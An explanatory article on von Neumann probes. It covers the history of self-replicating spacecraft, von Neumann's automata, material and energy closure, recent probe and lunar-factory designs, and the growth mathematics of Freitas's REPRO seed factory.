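# Self-replicating machines and von Neumann probes: how copying on site changes interstellar resource extraction

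## What a von Neumann probe is and where the idea came from

A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, mines material there, builds working copies of itself and launches them towards further stars. It is named after John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-born American mathematician who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could, in principle, build another machine as complicated as itself. Nobody has built such a probe, or any machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Engineers and physicists have produced calculations, some of them quite detailed, and a good deal of conjecture.

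Von Neumann probes matter for mining other stars because they could let a fleet grow after it leaves home. A civilization could build every craft at home, giving it a supplied fleet, which is limited by what its shipyards can make and shrinks with each breakdown. Or it could send out craft that build more craft at the sites they reach, giving it a replicating fleet. Whether a replicating fleet could enlarge itself depends on engineering that no one has yet done.

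### What counts as a copy

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines, that builds a working copy of itself from materials around it. For example, an excavator, a refinery and an assembly robot might together copy the whole set, even if none of them could copy itself alone. The copy must also be able to replicate, or the process stops after one generation (one step from a machine to its copies).

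The phrase "materials around it" is vague, since it could cover a device that only has to join two finished halves, which is an easy job. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, warned that a theorist who starts from parts that are too large and too capable has "defined the whole problem away". The opposite complaint is that a machine drawing on a stockroom of parts isn't really reproducing at all. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, replied that people need a stockroom too, of air, water and food. Both points seem right, and together they make replication a matter of degree. A probe has to meet a high standard because no one supplies parts at another star.

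A fully automated car factory would become a self-replicating machine if it could also make every machine it contains and obtain the materials for them. Von Neumann pointed out that his copying machine could build another object alongside its copy, much as organisms produce things besides offspring. A mining probe would need this ability if its makers wanted anything from it other than more probes.

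A computer virus can make a thousand copies of itself in seconds, but it copies only information and relies on a computer that someone else built and powers. By 1980 Freitas could list self-copying programs among the replicators that already existed, along with a few simple mechanical devices that reproduced in specially prepared surroundings, but none of these had to find ore. A growing crystal also reproduces itself under any naive definition. To exclude crystals, von Neumann suggested requiring that a true self-reproducer also be able to pass on changes to its descendants.

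### A probe that does not copy itself

Most thinking about interstellar probes began with a fleet supplied from home. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960), a radio scientist at Stanford, asked how an advanced society would try to contact younger ones. He doubted that it would keep a thousand powerful transmitters running for years on the chance of a listener, and thought it more likely to send "modest probes" to about a thousand stars. Each probe would settle into orbit at a distance where temperatures suit life, listen for radio signals, and repeat them back, so that the inhabitants heard their own broadcasts as echoes. Once the inhabitants repeated the echo, a conversation could start.

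A Bracewell probe, as people now call it, carries messages and has a good computer. It doesn't mine or build anything, and all thousand probes are built at home.

By Bracewell's own estimates, the number of probes needed rises steeply with distance. He estimated that about a thousand stars within 100 light-years might support life, and about ten million within 2,000 light-years. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, roughly 9.5 trillion kilometres. Reaching twenty times as far would therefore take ten thousand times as many probes. He trusted his curve only to within a factor of ten, but an error of that size would hardly change the conclusion. He counted only the 5 per cent of stars that might support life, which a miner needn't care about, so a miner would have something like twenty times as many targets at any given range.

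Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, found self-copying probes superior for searches of more than a thousand stars, out beyond 100 light-years, which is close to where Bracewell had stopped. They compared probes for exploration, so the crossover point between the two strategies need not be the same for mining. An exploration probe only has to look for life and radio home, whereas a mining fleet has to do something with what it digs up.

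### From automata to starships

Von Neumann described his self-copying machine to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in June 1948. He spoke about it again at the Hixon Symposium that September and in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In the autumn of 1952 he began a long manuscript, worked on it for about a year and left it unfinished. Arthur Burks, who had worked with him on early computers, edited the Illinois lectures and the manuscript, completed the design, and published it all as a book in 1966.

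Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. A machine tool, however, is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann showed on paper that a machine could make something as complicated as itself, or more so, if it carried a coded description of itself, which it both followed and copied.

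Von Neumann's machine floats in a container among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, such as girders, switches and a sort of artificial muscle. He left fuel and energy out of the first design. He acknowledged that starting from finished parts threw "half of the problom out the window", possibly the more important half, which is how real matter comes to form such parts. That half is the one that matters for mining, because a probe at an asteroid finds rock and metal and has to make its own parts.

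Von Neumann's text does not support the widely repeated statement, found in encyclopaedia articles among other places, that he showed self-replicating spacecraft to be the most effective way to mine a moon or an asteroid belt. The book's index has no entry for space travel, asteroids or mining, and the machine in the lectures has no engine and does not dig ore. Some versions of the statement cite Freitas's 1980 paper, but Freitas credits von Neumann there with models of machine copying and does not mention a mining proposal. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) found no evidence that von Neumann ever described a self-replicating machine for interstellar exploration or communication. He may have said something similar in conversation, but without a record of it, the mining argument should be attributed to later writers.

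The idea seems to have appeared first in science fiction. Freitas and Merkle mention A. E. van Vogt's *Voyage of the Space Beagle* (1950), in which self-replicating factories eventually fill a galaxy. They credit Michael Arbib with raising the idea first in the scientific literature, in a 1974 book chapter on communication with other civilizations. Arbib imagined a machine that makes copies of itself out of interstellar gas each time it has travelled a set distance, so that a sphere of machines expands from the home planet without thinning out. This is already a replicating fleet, because the number of machines must rise as the sphere grows and none of the new ones come from the home planet. Arbib also asked what would happen if the machines began to mutate.

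Nigel Calder took up the idea informally in *Spaceships of the Mind* (1978), and Chris Boyce treated it more fully in *Extraterrestrial Encounter* (1979). According to Darling's online encyclopaedia entry *von Neumann probe*, Boyce acknowledged that he got the idea from Arbib. By then the scheme no longer involved interstellar gas. In Boyce's version, whose outline has changed little since, the probe carries an engine and a replicator with human-level intelligence. It looks for raw material in bodies such as asteroids and builds several copies of itself, including the rocket engines, to send to the next set of stars. It then explores the system it is in.

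Two papers published in 1980 made the outline detailed enough to debate with numbers. Freitas produced the first engineering study, which described a vehicle whose landed equipment grows into a factory and launches a new probe about a thousand years after arrival. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, argued that the absence of such machines from the solar system means that no other civilization in the galaxy could have built them. Many writers credit Tipler with inventing the probe, partly because he did not mention his predecessors until thirteen years later.

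Tipler (1981), in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of his paper, added an economic argument. He observed that the resources of an uninhabited star system are of no use to anyone until a spacecraft gets there, so a probe that builds its successors from them uses material that had no other use. On this basis he estimated that exploring the whole galaxy would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme, because the makers would pay for only three slow probes. This estimate is much too optimistic because it more or less takes the self-copying machine, which is the hard part, as given, on the ground that people would develop it for other purposes anyway.

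In the same year, mining became prominent in work for NASA on sites much closer to Earth. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a ten-week summer study held in 1980 and includes a chapter on a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Darling also mentions Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who studied self-replicating systems for mining beyond the Earth.

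Freitas and Merkle object to the name "von Neumann probe" because it credits a man who did not propose such probes, and because "von Neumann machine" already means an ordinary stored-program computer. They suggest "Arbib machines" but settle on "self-replicating probes". Their objection is fair, but "von Neumann probe" is still the usual name.

### Distances, speeds and raw materials

Tipler took five light-years as the average distance between stars. Designers usually give speeds as fractions of *c*, the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second), so 0.1*c* is a tenth of the speed of light. The travel times below leave out time spent speeding up, slowing down and stopping on the way.

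| Distance | Radio signal, one way | Trip at 0.1c | Trip at 0.01c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years (a neighbouring star) | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 light-years (Bracewell's thousand stars) | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 100,000 light-years (rough width of the Milky Way) | 100,000 years | 1 million years | 10 million years |

No spacecraft has reached either speed. Tipler puts the Voyager probes at about 0.00006c, so they would take some 80,000 years to travel five light-years. He thought chemical rockets could reach 0.0003c by swinging past Jupiter and then close to the Sun, which would cut the trip to about 17,000 years. The higher speeds come from designs that have not been built. The best known is Project Daedalus, a 1970s British Interplanetary Society study of a fusion-powered probe that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, at roughly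 0.12c.

A mining probe has to stop at its target, which takes far more fuel than flying past, because the craft must first accelerate all the fuel that it will later burn to brake. When Freitas adapted the Daedalus design to stop, with about twice the payload, the launch mass rose from 54,500 tonnes to 10.7 million tonnes. Nearly all of that was fuel, and each copy would need the same amount again from the place where it was built.

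Radio is ten times faster than a probe at 0.1c, so the makers can get improved plans to a craft already in flight before it reaches its destination. Tipler concluded that such a probe never goes out of date. But getting an answer from the makers takes ten years for a probe five light-years away and 200 years for one 100 light-years away, so the probes have to handle anything urgent by themselves.

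Freitas assumed that the asteroid material available to the probes would average about 75 per cent silicate rock and 20 per cent nickel-iron, with the rest an iron sulphide. Oxygen, iron, silicon and magnesium make up more than nine tenths of it by weight. Aluminium makes up about 1 per cent, and molybdenum, which his design needs in quantity, less than two parts per million. He assumed that a small moon of a giant planet would have a similar composition, since some of Jupiter's outer moons look like captured asteroids. Comets contain ices of water, ammonia and methane mixed with dust.

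Gas giants are mostly hydrogen and helium, but they also hold the two fusion fuels in Freitas's design, deuterium and helium-3, at around 25 parts per million each. Although these concentrations are low, the total amount is enormous. By weight, his probe needs far more from the gas giant than from the moon.

These figures describe our own solar system as astronomers understood it in 1980. Tipler expected similar debris around any star, including double stars, although nobody had yet found a planet orbiting another ordinary star. Astronomers have since found thousands of them, along with discs of the kind of dust that colliding asteroids and comets would produce. His assumption therefore looks much safer now.

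## How a machine can build a copy of itself

Von Neumann solved the logical half of the copying problem in the 1940s. The industrial half requires a probe to carry or build mines, refineries and workshops that can together make everything they contain. So far, the smallest system that has clearly done this is something like a national economy.

### A description used twice

A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete description of itself. If that description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, which must include another, and so on. Freitas and Gilbreath list this infinite regress among the usual arguments that machines cannot reproduce. They also list a variant in which the machine examines itself instead of carrying a description. Such a machine could not examine the organ it uses for examining, but a second organ would solve this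 because each could examine the other.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by dividing the machine into pieces with different jobs, which Freitas and Merkle set out as follows:

- A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies, as long as the parts are to hand.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, switches the constructor and the copier on in turn.
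- A description, written f(A + B + C), specifies how to build A, B and C, and contains nothing about itself.

The whole machine is therefore (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C). To reproduce, C switches on B, which makes a second copy of the description. C then switches on A, which follows the original description, builds a new constructor, copier and controller, and joins them to the copied description. There are now two complete machines, and the new one can do the same. Construction can also come before copying, as it does in von Neumann's informal account of the machine floating among its parts.

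A self-copying machine avoids an infinite regress because its description doesn't have to describe itself. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as marks to copy. It can copy the marks without interpreting them, so the same copier works for any description. For example, a workshop with a photocopier and a manual for building workshops and photocopiers can fully equip a second workshop. It follows the manual to build the workshop and the photocopier, and it photocopies the manual, so the manual doesn't need a chapter on making manuals.

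The copier also doesn't need to be more complex to copy a longer description. To make the machine build an extra device, D, alongside its copy, the makers only have to add a description of D to the text.

Living cells turned out to copy themselves in much the same way. Ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions, and enzymes called DNA polymerases copy the DNA without interpreting it. Von Neumann gave his lectures several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

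Von Neumann also assumed a universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine from a given set of parts. Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, calls this absurd overkill for a machine that only has to replicate. That seems right for a probe, which needs to build only itself and perhaps a few dozen other useful things.

### The floating machine and the grid

Von Neumann described his machine in two settings. The one with floating parts is called the kinematic model because it deals with movement and contact. Freitas and Merkle report that this model might need as few as eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle, a device that joins parts and a device that cuts them apart.

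The machine has to identify the parts it catches. Two contacts stick out from its body, and the machine tests any part that drifts against them. A part that passes on a signal is not a girder, and a part that contracts is a muscle. If it is the wrong part, the machine releases it and waits for another. The machine's memory is a zigzag chain of girders, in which an extra girder at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0, so the machine can write its own memory with the tools it uses for building. Von Neumann never finished the design. One estimate put the number of parts at hundreds of thousands or even millions.

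Von Neumann seems to have been dissatisfied with this model because he couldn't prove much about it. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician who had worked with him on the atomic bomb, suggested a grid of identical squares instead. In von Neumann's resulting cellular model, each square, or cell, is in one of 29 states. Its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours, and the same rule applies to every cell.

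Nearly all the cells begin blank. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that ordinary signals carry information along lines of active cells, while special signals activate blank cells or make active cells blank again. The machine is a pattern of active cells, and it builds its copy by sending special signals along an arm that extends into the blank cells. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full computer version in 1995, with slightly altered rules. The machine's body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315, and it needed about 63 billion steps to make one copy.

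The cellular model proves that a machine can reproduce without losing complexity, and so refutes the argument from infinite regress. But building in the grid uses no raw materials or energy. Any blank cell can become any component, and no cell wears out, runs short of power or contains the wrong metal. The kinematic model is closer to engineering, but neither model addresses whether a machine can build a copy of itself starting from rock.

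### What closure requires

Engineers use the term closure for the degree to which a system can make everything its copy needs. Freitas and Merkle compare what a factory can produce with what it is made of and consumes. If it can't produce something it is made of or consumes, it can't copy itself unaided. A probe needs closure in materials, parts, energy and information.

Materials closure means obtaining every necessary chemical element in usable form. Freitas made the first detailed attempt to calculate it, for his 1980 probe. As Freitas and Merkle recount, he listed 86 kinds of device in the spacecraft, converted the list into masses of 84 chemical elements (most of those that occur in nature), and compared those masses with what he expected to find in a giant planet's atmosphere and on one of its moons. Nobody had a real parts list, so he assumed that the probe had roughly the same composition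 as the materials American manufacturing consumed between 1972 and 1976, with some adjustments. He also assumed ore-processing equipment ten times better than the equipment of his day. Because these inputs were guesses, his calculation is useful mainly as a method.

Parts closure means turning those elements into every component. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit came close. It turned iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber, largely from Ford's own mines and plantations, into finished cars. This was closure for the car, but the complex didn't build copies of itself. George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, pointed out that American factories taken together do produce more American factories, so full closure must be possible. Some critics object that those factories depend on people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which produces all of its own structure counts as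 self-replicating no matter who operates it.

Friedman's argument does show that closure is possible, but only for a system with a workforce of millions spread across a continent. It leaves open how small a closed system can be, and for a probe the size is nearly everything. The NASA summer study proposed to start its lunar factory from a seed of 100 tons. (A seed is the equipment first landed at a site, from which a larger industry grows.)

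The same study tried to turn closure into an engineering procedure. Designers would check first whether the factory could make every kind of part, then whether it could make enough of each, and then whether it could make them fast enough. They would add a machine to fill each gap they found, but the factory would have to make that machine's parts too. A lathe needs a motor, the motor needs copper wire, and the wire needs a die harder than copper to draw it through, so one gap can easily lead to three. The designers would have to repeat the procedure many times, and nobody has yet completed it for a real factory.

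Energy closure means that the factory can build the power plant that runs it. Over its life, the plant must also produce more energy than it took to mine and refine its materials and build it. Sunlight weakens quickly with distance from the Sun. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) gives about 1,374 watts per square metre near Earth and 50 near Jupiter, so a solar-powered factory at Jupiter would need about 27 times the panel area for the same power.

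Information closure covers both the description of the machine and the control of all its work. A factory on the Moon could leave part of the control to people on Earth, who would wait only a few seconds for a response. A probe at another star would wait years for an answer from Earth, so it has to carry its own control system. Freitas and Merkle treat self-copying computer viruses as proof that complete information closure is possible. The proof is rather narrow, since a virus doesn't have to diagnose faults in physical equipment such as a furnace.

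### The last one per cent

A system with partial closure needs its makers to supply some of its parts. Freitas and Merkle report that preliminary studies of space manufacturing estimate the attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent for particular products. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent are sometimes called "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which people need but cannot make.

Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and makes 99 per cent of that mass itself. Its makers must then supply 1 tonne for each copy. If they deliver 10 tonnes a year, the factory and all its descendants can complete at most ten copies a year between them. This limit is the same in the first year, with one factory, as it is a century later, with a thousand. The thousand factories could make a thousand sets of frames and furnaces, but 990 of those would stand idle waiting for chips.

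A self-replicating system can make at most S / (M × (1 − k)) copies a year, where S is the mass of parts it imports each year, M is the mass of one copy and k is the share of that mass that the system makes itself. The table applies this limit to a 100-tonne factory that imports 10 tonnes of parts a year.

| Share made on site | Imported parts per copy | Most copies per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 tonnes | 1 every ten years |
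| 70% | 30 tonnes | 1 every three years |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 10 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 100 |
| 100% | none | no limit from supply |

Partial closure is still very useful near Earth. Friedman noted that 96 per cent closure would cut the material shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. But the supply line limits the number of factories added each year to a fixed amount, however many are already working. Each new machine adds to the rate of building only in the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

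Between stars the supply line is hardly usable. Each shipment would spend decades on the way even to a neighbouring star, and the makers would have to build a craft to carry it. A probe could take a stock of imported parts along instead. With 10 tonnes on board, the 99 per cent system could have ten descendants in all, no matter how they divided the stock among themselves, and then the line would end. (Makers who wanted the line to end could arrange this on purpose.)

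Percentages by mass also understate the problem. The last 1 per cent consists of whatever was too hard to make on site, so going from 99 to 100 per cent may well take more work than everything before it.

### The parts that are hardest to make

Microchips are widely considered the hardest parts for a self-replicating machine to make. Friedman objected that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, but that at a chip a minute it would make its own weight in chips in only 24 days. Copying the machine, however, also requires making parts such as lenses, pumps and vacuum chambers, and each of these needs further equipment.

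The NASA study treated electronics separately from the rest of its factory. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, gives the chip-making equipment an estimated mass of 7,000 kg, about 7 per cent of the original seed's mass, and a power demand of perhaps 20 kilowatts. The mass estimate comes from a personal communication in 1980, when chips were far simpler than they are now. A probe could perhaps manage with chips of that era, but its computers would be as limited as those of 1980.

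A bearing is only a few rings and balls of steel, but the balls have to be very hard and very nearly perfect spheres, or the bearing wears out. Making them takes special alloys, careful grinding, and an instrument that can measure errors smaller than the ones the factory is trying to remove. Precision instruments are even harder to make, because something has to calibrate them. If a factory's standard of length drifts, its new parts may fit one another but not anything built earlier.

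Refining uses acids, molten salts and catalysts, which are easy to overlook because they don't end up in the finished machine or on its parts list. A factory could make 100 per cent of its own mass and still stop for lack of hydrochloric acid. Recycling these chemicals helps a great deal, but a little is lost in every cycle, and the chlorine and carbon needed to replace the losses are scarce on the Moon.

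Freitas and Merkle think that much of this difficulty would disappear in machines built at the scale of molecules. They cite the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a molecular arm with about four million atoms but only about 50 parts, which could in theory assemble its own mass in about four seconds. Nobody has built the arm, and the four-second estimate assumes a million operations a second.

### A probe that copies most of its mass

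Borgue and Hein, of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies in London, asked how much of a small probe could be copied with existing or nearly existing technology. Their probe weighs about 70 kg. A robotic arm collects asteroid material, a 5 kg printer shapes a paste of metal powder and organic binder into parts, and heat burns off the binder and fuses the metal. The arm then assembles the parts. The metal would come from metallic asteroids and the binder from carbon-rich ones, so the probe has to visit both kinds. It moves between them with small thrusters, which can use heated water as propellant.

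Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate roughly 70 per cent of its mass, or 47 of its 70 kg. It would make structures, brackets, antennas, connectors and mechanical parts. Computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers, wiring and power cables would come from Earth. They judged that 3D printers able to make electronics and solar cells were too heavy and complicated to copy.

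Even 70 per cent is probably too high, because the 47 kg includes the entire printer and the entire 40 kg mining module, although the electrical parts of both are on the list of things to bring. Digging up the raw material could also be slow. The arm is inspired by NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, which brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu. That sampler was built for science, not bulk mining, but at 120 grams a time the probe would need nearly 400 grabs to collect 47 kg, even if all the material were usable metal.

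The need for imported parts limits how much launch mass copying saves. Each copy needs 23 kg from Earth, about 2 kg less than the 25 kg an ordinary probe with no mining or printing equipment would weigh. These savings must offset the extra 45 kg of the first self-replicating probe. Borgue and Hein calculate that the scheme becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 copies. However, the masses above put the crossover nearer to 24 probes, and an imported share of exactly 30 per cent puts it at about 13, so the figure of 17 is unreliable. They estimate that raising the copied share to 75 per cent would lower the crossover to seven. None of these figures includes the cost of developing the probe.

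Borgue and Hein conclude that complete self-replication is not feasible with current technology, though in 2020 they thought their design could fly as a demonstration within ten years. The design has to stay in the solar system because it runs on sunlight and could not make nuclear fuel from asteroids, which contain too little uranium and thorium. It is therefore not a von Neumann probe in the sense used here. The copying process is the part most in doubt, and Borgue and Hein acknowledge that they gave up detail on it to cover the rest of the spacecraft.

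### A factory designed around what the Moon has

Borgue and Hein import the difficult parts, but Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, tries to design a machine that doesn't need them. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he gives a short list of materials that he thinks can cover every function in the factory, including iron, aluminium, nickel, tungsten, glass, ceramics and silicone plastic. He describes the excavators, refineries and assembly robots as different arrangements of electric motors under electronic control. He argues that if a 3D printer can make motors and electronics, the machine can build all of this equipment.

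He proposes building the electronics from vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. A tube needs only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, and tolerates much rougher manufacturing than a chip.

The materials come from what Ellery calls an industrial ecology, a chain of chemical processes in which one process uses another's leftovers. Hydrochloric acid breaks down anorthite, a common mineral of the lunar highlands, into compounds that yield alumina and silica. Hydrogen reacts with ilmenite, from the dark lunar plains, to give iron, titanium oxide and water. A bath of molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000°C then removes the oxygen from the purified oxides and leaves metal powder, which a printer can use directly. Carbon monoxide separates nickel from meteoritic iron by turning the nickel into a gas at only 55°C. The chain recovers the acid and rebuilds the carbon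 electrodes that the molten salt process consumes.

Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that a probe should set up this industry on a large moon, because different asteroids hold different materials and loose rock is hard to handle with almost no gravity. Borgue and Hein rejected large moons because landing and taking off use so much energy. Both objections are sound, and a probe small enough to supply itself from asteroids may be too small to hold a complete industry. Ellery's lunar factory still needs some asteroid material to reach full closure, either from meteorites already on the Moon or from asteroids brought there.

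Ellery assumes that a fully grown factory module weighs 20 tonnes and needs 2 megawatts of electricity, the output of a solar array 100 metres square at 15 per cent efficiency. He puts each module's output at 60 tonnes a year, so 2 megawatts running all year would supply about 290 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product. Smelting aluminium on Earth, a process that uses a lot of electricity, takes around 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. By this rough check, 2 megawatts is ample for producing bulk metal and might be enough for the whole production chain, but no one has run it all to find out.

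The factory must also make its own power plant. At one kilogram per square metre, a solar array would weigh 10 tonnes, half as much as the module, and it would be in darkness for two weeks of every month. Ellery prefers Magnox reactors, an old British nuclear design, with fuel bred from lunar thorium. By his figures, a module would use about 2.5 kg of thorium a year. Even in the richest large region of the Moon, supplying this would mean extracting all the thorium from at least 250 tonnes of soil a year, which is not excessive.

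Ellery's reactor shows how meeting one need creates others. It requires stainless steel, which contains chromium, and producing chromium takes a sequence of reactions that wasn't in the original chain. The steel normally contains molybdenum and manganese too, but these are scarce on the Moon and hard to extract, so Ellery leaves them out and expects careful design to compensate. It may, but an engineer would still want to see the reactor vessel tested.

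Ellery and his colleagues have built some of the pieces of a self-replicating machine. They have melted aluminium alloy with focused light and deposited it directly onto silicone plastic, and they have made an electric motor with several 3D printing techniques. The motor had wound wire coils and needed some assembly by hand. They used an earlier printed motor, with printed gears, to fold a pair of jointed panels. As of 2022 they had not printed a vacuum tube. This is progress on the right problem, but it is still much too far from a factory that can build other factories to call one "imminent".

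Vacuum tubes are also much bulkier than the transistors on a chip. ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed about 30 tons, while the chips that run modern AI have tens of billions of transistors each. A probe that works alone for centuries needs a very capable control system, which is easier to build with chips, but tubes make closure easier. Ellery proposes building neural networks directly as analogue circuits, which would need fewer tubes for the same job. He has not shown that such a circuit could run a factory, and until someone does, the control system is probably the hardest imported part to eliminate.

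### What exists in 2026

The closest things to a self-replicating machine so far either print some of their own parts or assemble themselves from parts that people made.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts. Its owner buys the motors and electronics and assembles the new printer. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), at Johns Hopkins University, built a robot that assembled a working replica of itself from six prefabricated subsystems in partly prepared surroundings. This is von Neumann's floating machine with six large parts instead of perhaps a million small ones. The experiment demonstrated assembly but none of the steps before it, such as making the parts.

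Some of the earlier steps have been tried separately. Borgue and Hein describe a printer that has made plastic parts aboard the International Space Station since 2016. They also describe an object that the company Planetary Resources printed from powdered meteorite metal, though the powder was already on Earth. Nobody has yet combined mining, refining, printing and assembly into a single automatic process, even on Earth with engineers available to help.

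The control system has changed most since these studies appeared. In 2020 Borgue and Hein named immature AI as a main obstacle and kept their probe small partly so that people on Earth could manage it. That judgement is now out of date for planning. By late 2026 AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Scheduling a factory, adapting a design to the local ore and choosing which machine to build next are roughly similar tasks.

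It is harder to judge whether AI could handle repairs. An AI system may well be able to diagnose a failing pump from its sensor readings. A robot must then take the pump apart in dust and vacuum, make a replacement and fit it, and another robot must repair the first if it breaks down. Ellery argues that language models are a poor basis for such work because they learn from text and lack direct contact with the physical world. He may be underrating them, but no AI system has kept a mine, a refinery and a machine shop running for years without human workers, and a probe would have to do so for much longer. Present AI could do much of the planning a replicating factory needs, but the chips it runs on would have to come from outside the factory.

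Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, has said that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and solar panels will together be the first von Neumann machine, able to copy itself from raw materials found in space. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years. Neither company has demonstrated a machine that does what he describes.

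A capable humanoid robot would help with assembly and repair, which factories still need people to do. It would not solve the problem of making materials and parts, because the robot itself contains motors, bearings, batteries and chips. If Optimus robots assembled more Optimus robots from delivered components, they would do what Lee and Chirikjian's robot did with its six subsystems, on a far larger and more useful scale. A lunar city could also keep growing for decades using chips from Earth, at a rate set by the number of ships carrying them.

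## How a landed seed grows into an industry

Freitas's 1980 probe design, REPRO, is the most detailed account of a seed growing at another star. The starship goes into orbit around a gas giant's moon that is about 100 km across and lowers a 443-tonne seed to the surface. Over 500 years the seed grows into a factory of about 346,000 tonnes. The factory then takes another 500 years to build and fuel one new starship.

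The seed contains nine kinds of robot, including miners, refineries and machines that make and assemble parts. It also has two small balloon factories, which float in the gas giant's atmosphere and collect fusion fuel. The starship's 412-megawatt supply powers the seed. At first the seed uses less than a twentieth of that, so it can put off building power plants. About half the mass of the finished factory is equipment for collecting and hauling fuel.

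### The growth rate

A larger seed has more machines to build with, so Freitas assumed that it grows in proportion to its size:

M(t) = M₀ exp(Xt)

Here M₀ is the mass landed, M(t) is the mass after t years, and X is the mass of new machinery that each tonne of existing machinery makes in a year. Growing from 443 to 346,000 tonnes is a 781-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 781 is 6.66, so X is 6.66/500, or about 1.3 per cent a year. The doubling time is ln 2/X, or 52 years, so the mass doubles between nine and ten times during the 500-year growth phase.

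Freitas chose the 500-year period. He calculated how heavy the factory would have to be, then added up the mass of the robots it would need. They came to 283,000 tonnes, which left 18 per cent to spare. Halving the time would have meant doubling the refineries and fuel tankers, and the robots would no longer have fitted within that mass.

At 1.3 per cent a year, a tonne of machinery takes 75 years to make another tonne. Much of this slowness comes from the amount of rock that must be dug. With the composition Freitas borrowed from American industry, each tonne of machinery takes about 27,000 tonnes of rock, though he counted the rock for each element separately and the same rock could yield several. By his tables, more than four fifths of the rock would be dug for lead. Asteroids contain hardly any lead, and American industry used it in car batteries and petrol, so a real designer would leave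 most of it out. Freitas suggested that a design based on more common elements could cut the probe's mass or its replication time by a factor of ten or more.

### When to stop growing

While the seed copies itself, everything it produces adds to its capacity, so its output grows exponentially. A half-built starship adds no capacity, so once the factory switches to building one, it produces the same tonnage every year. Freitas calculated that a seed would need 390,000 years to finish a starship if it started building as soon as it landed.

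The number of copies therefore depends mostly on when the factory switches from growing to building them. The table applies Freitas's equation to several switching dates. It includes launches up to year 5,000, an age he thought a factory might reach with good error correction, and ignores breakdowns and shortages.

| Years spent growing | Factory mass | Time to build one probe | First launch | Probes launched by year 5,000 |
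|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 443 tonnes | 390,000 years | year 390,000 | 0 |
| 250 | 12,000 tonnes | 14,000 years | year 14,200 | 0 |
| 500 (REPRO) | 346,000 tonnes | 500 years | year 1,000 | 9 |
| 640 | 2.2 million tonnes | 77 years | year 720 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 270 million tonnes | 8 months | year 1,001 | about 6,000 |

Growing for 640 years gives the earliest first launch. A factory that grows for twice as long as REPRO's schedule allows launches its first probe less than a year later than one that follows the schedule, and by year 5,000 it has launched several hundred times as many. On these figures, Freitas's factory stops growing much too early.

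Freitas used the same approach inside the seed. The factory and its spares need about 11,100 tonnes of electronics, and chip-making is so slow that producing them at a steady rate would take 709 tonnes of fabricating robots, more than the whole seed weighs. Freitas instead gave the job to 81 tonnes of robots and split them in half. One half makes electronics from the first day. The other half spend 267 years only copying themselves, then they and their copies switch to electronics and end up making about 16 times as much as the first half.

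A mining company would have to choose between taking metal away and using it to build more machinery. Metal taken early can't go into machinery, so the company would harvest the most by taking almost nothing for a long time. Its owners might not be willing to wait that long.

### Wear and missing parts

REPRO's growth also depends on machines that hardly wear out. Freitas's allowance for repair shops and spares, which he took from the Daedalus design, is less than 0.1 per cent of the factory's mass a year.

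Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study of long-term settlements from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sets out the general condition for an industry to grow:

βu − δ > 0

In this formula, β is the share of output reinvested in new plant, u is the amount of new plant each tonne of plant can make in a year, and δ is the share of plant that wears out beyond repair each year. Suppose a factory can make 10 per cent of its own mass a year and loses 5 per cent to wear. If it reinvests everything, it grows by 5 per cent a year. If its owners take half the output, it stops growing.

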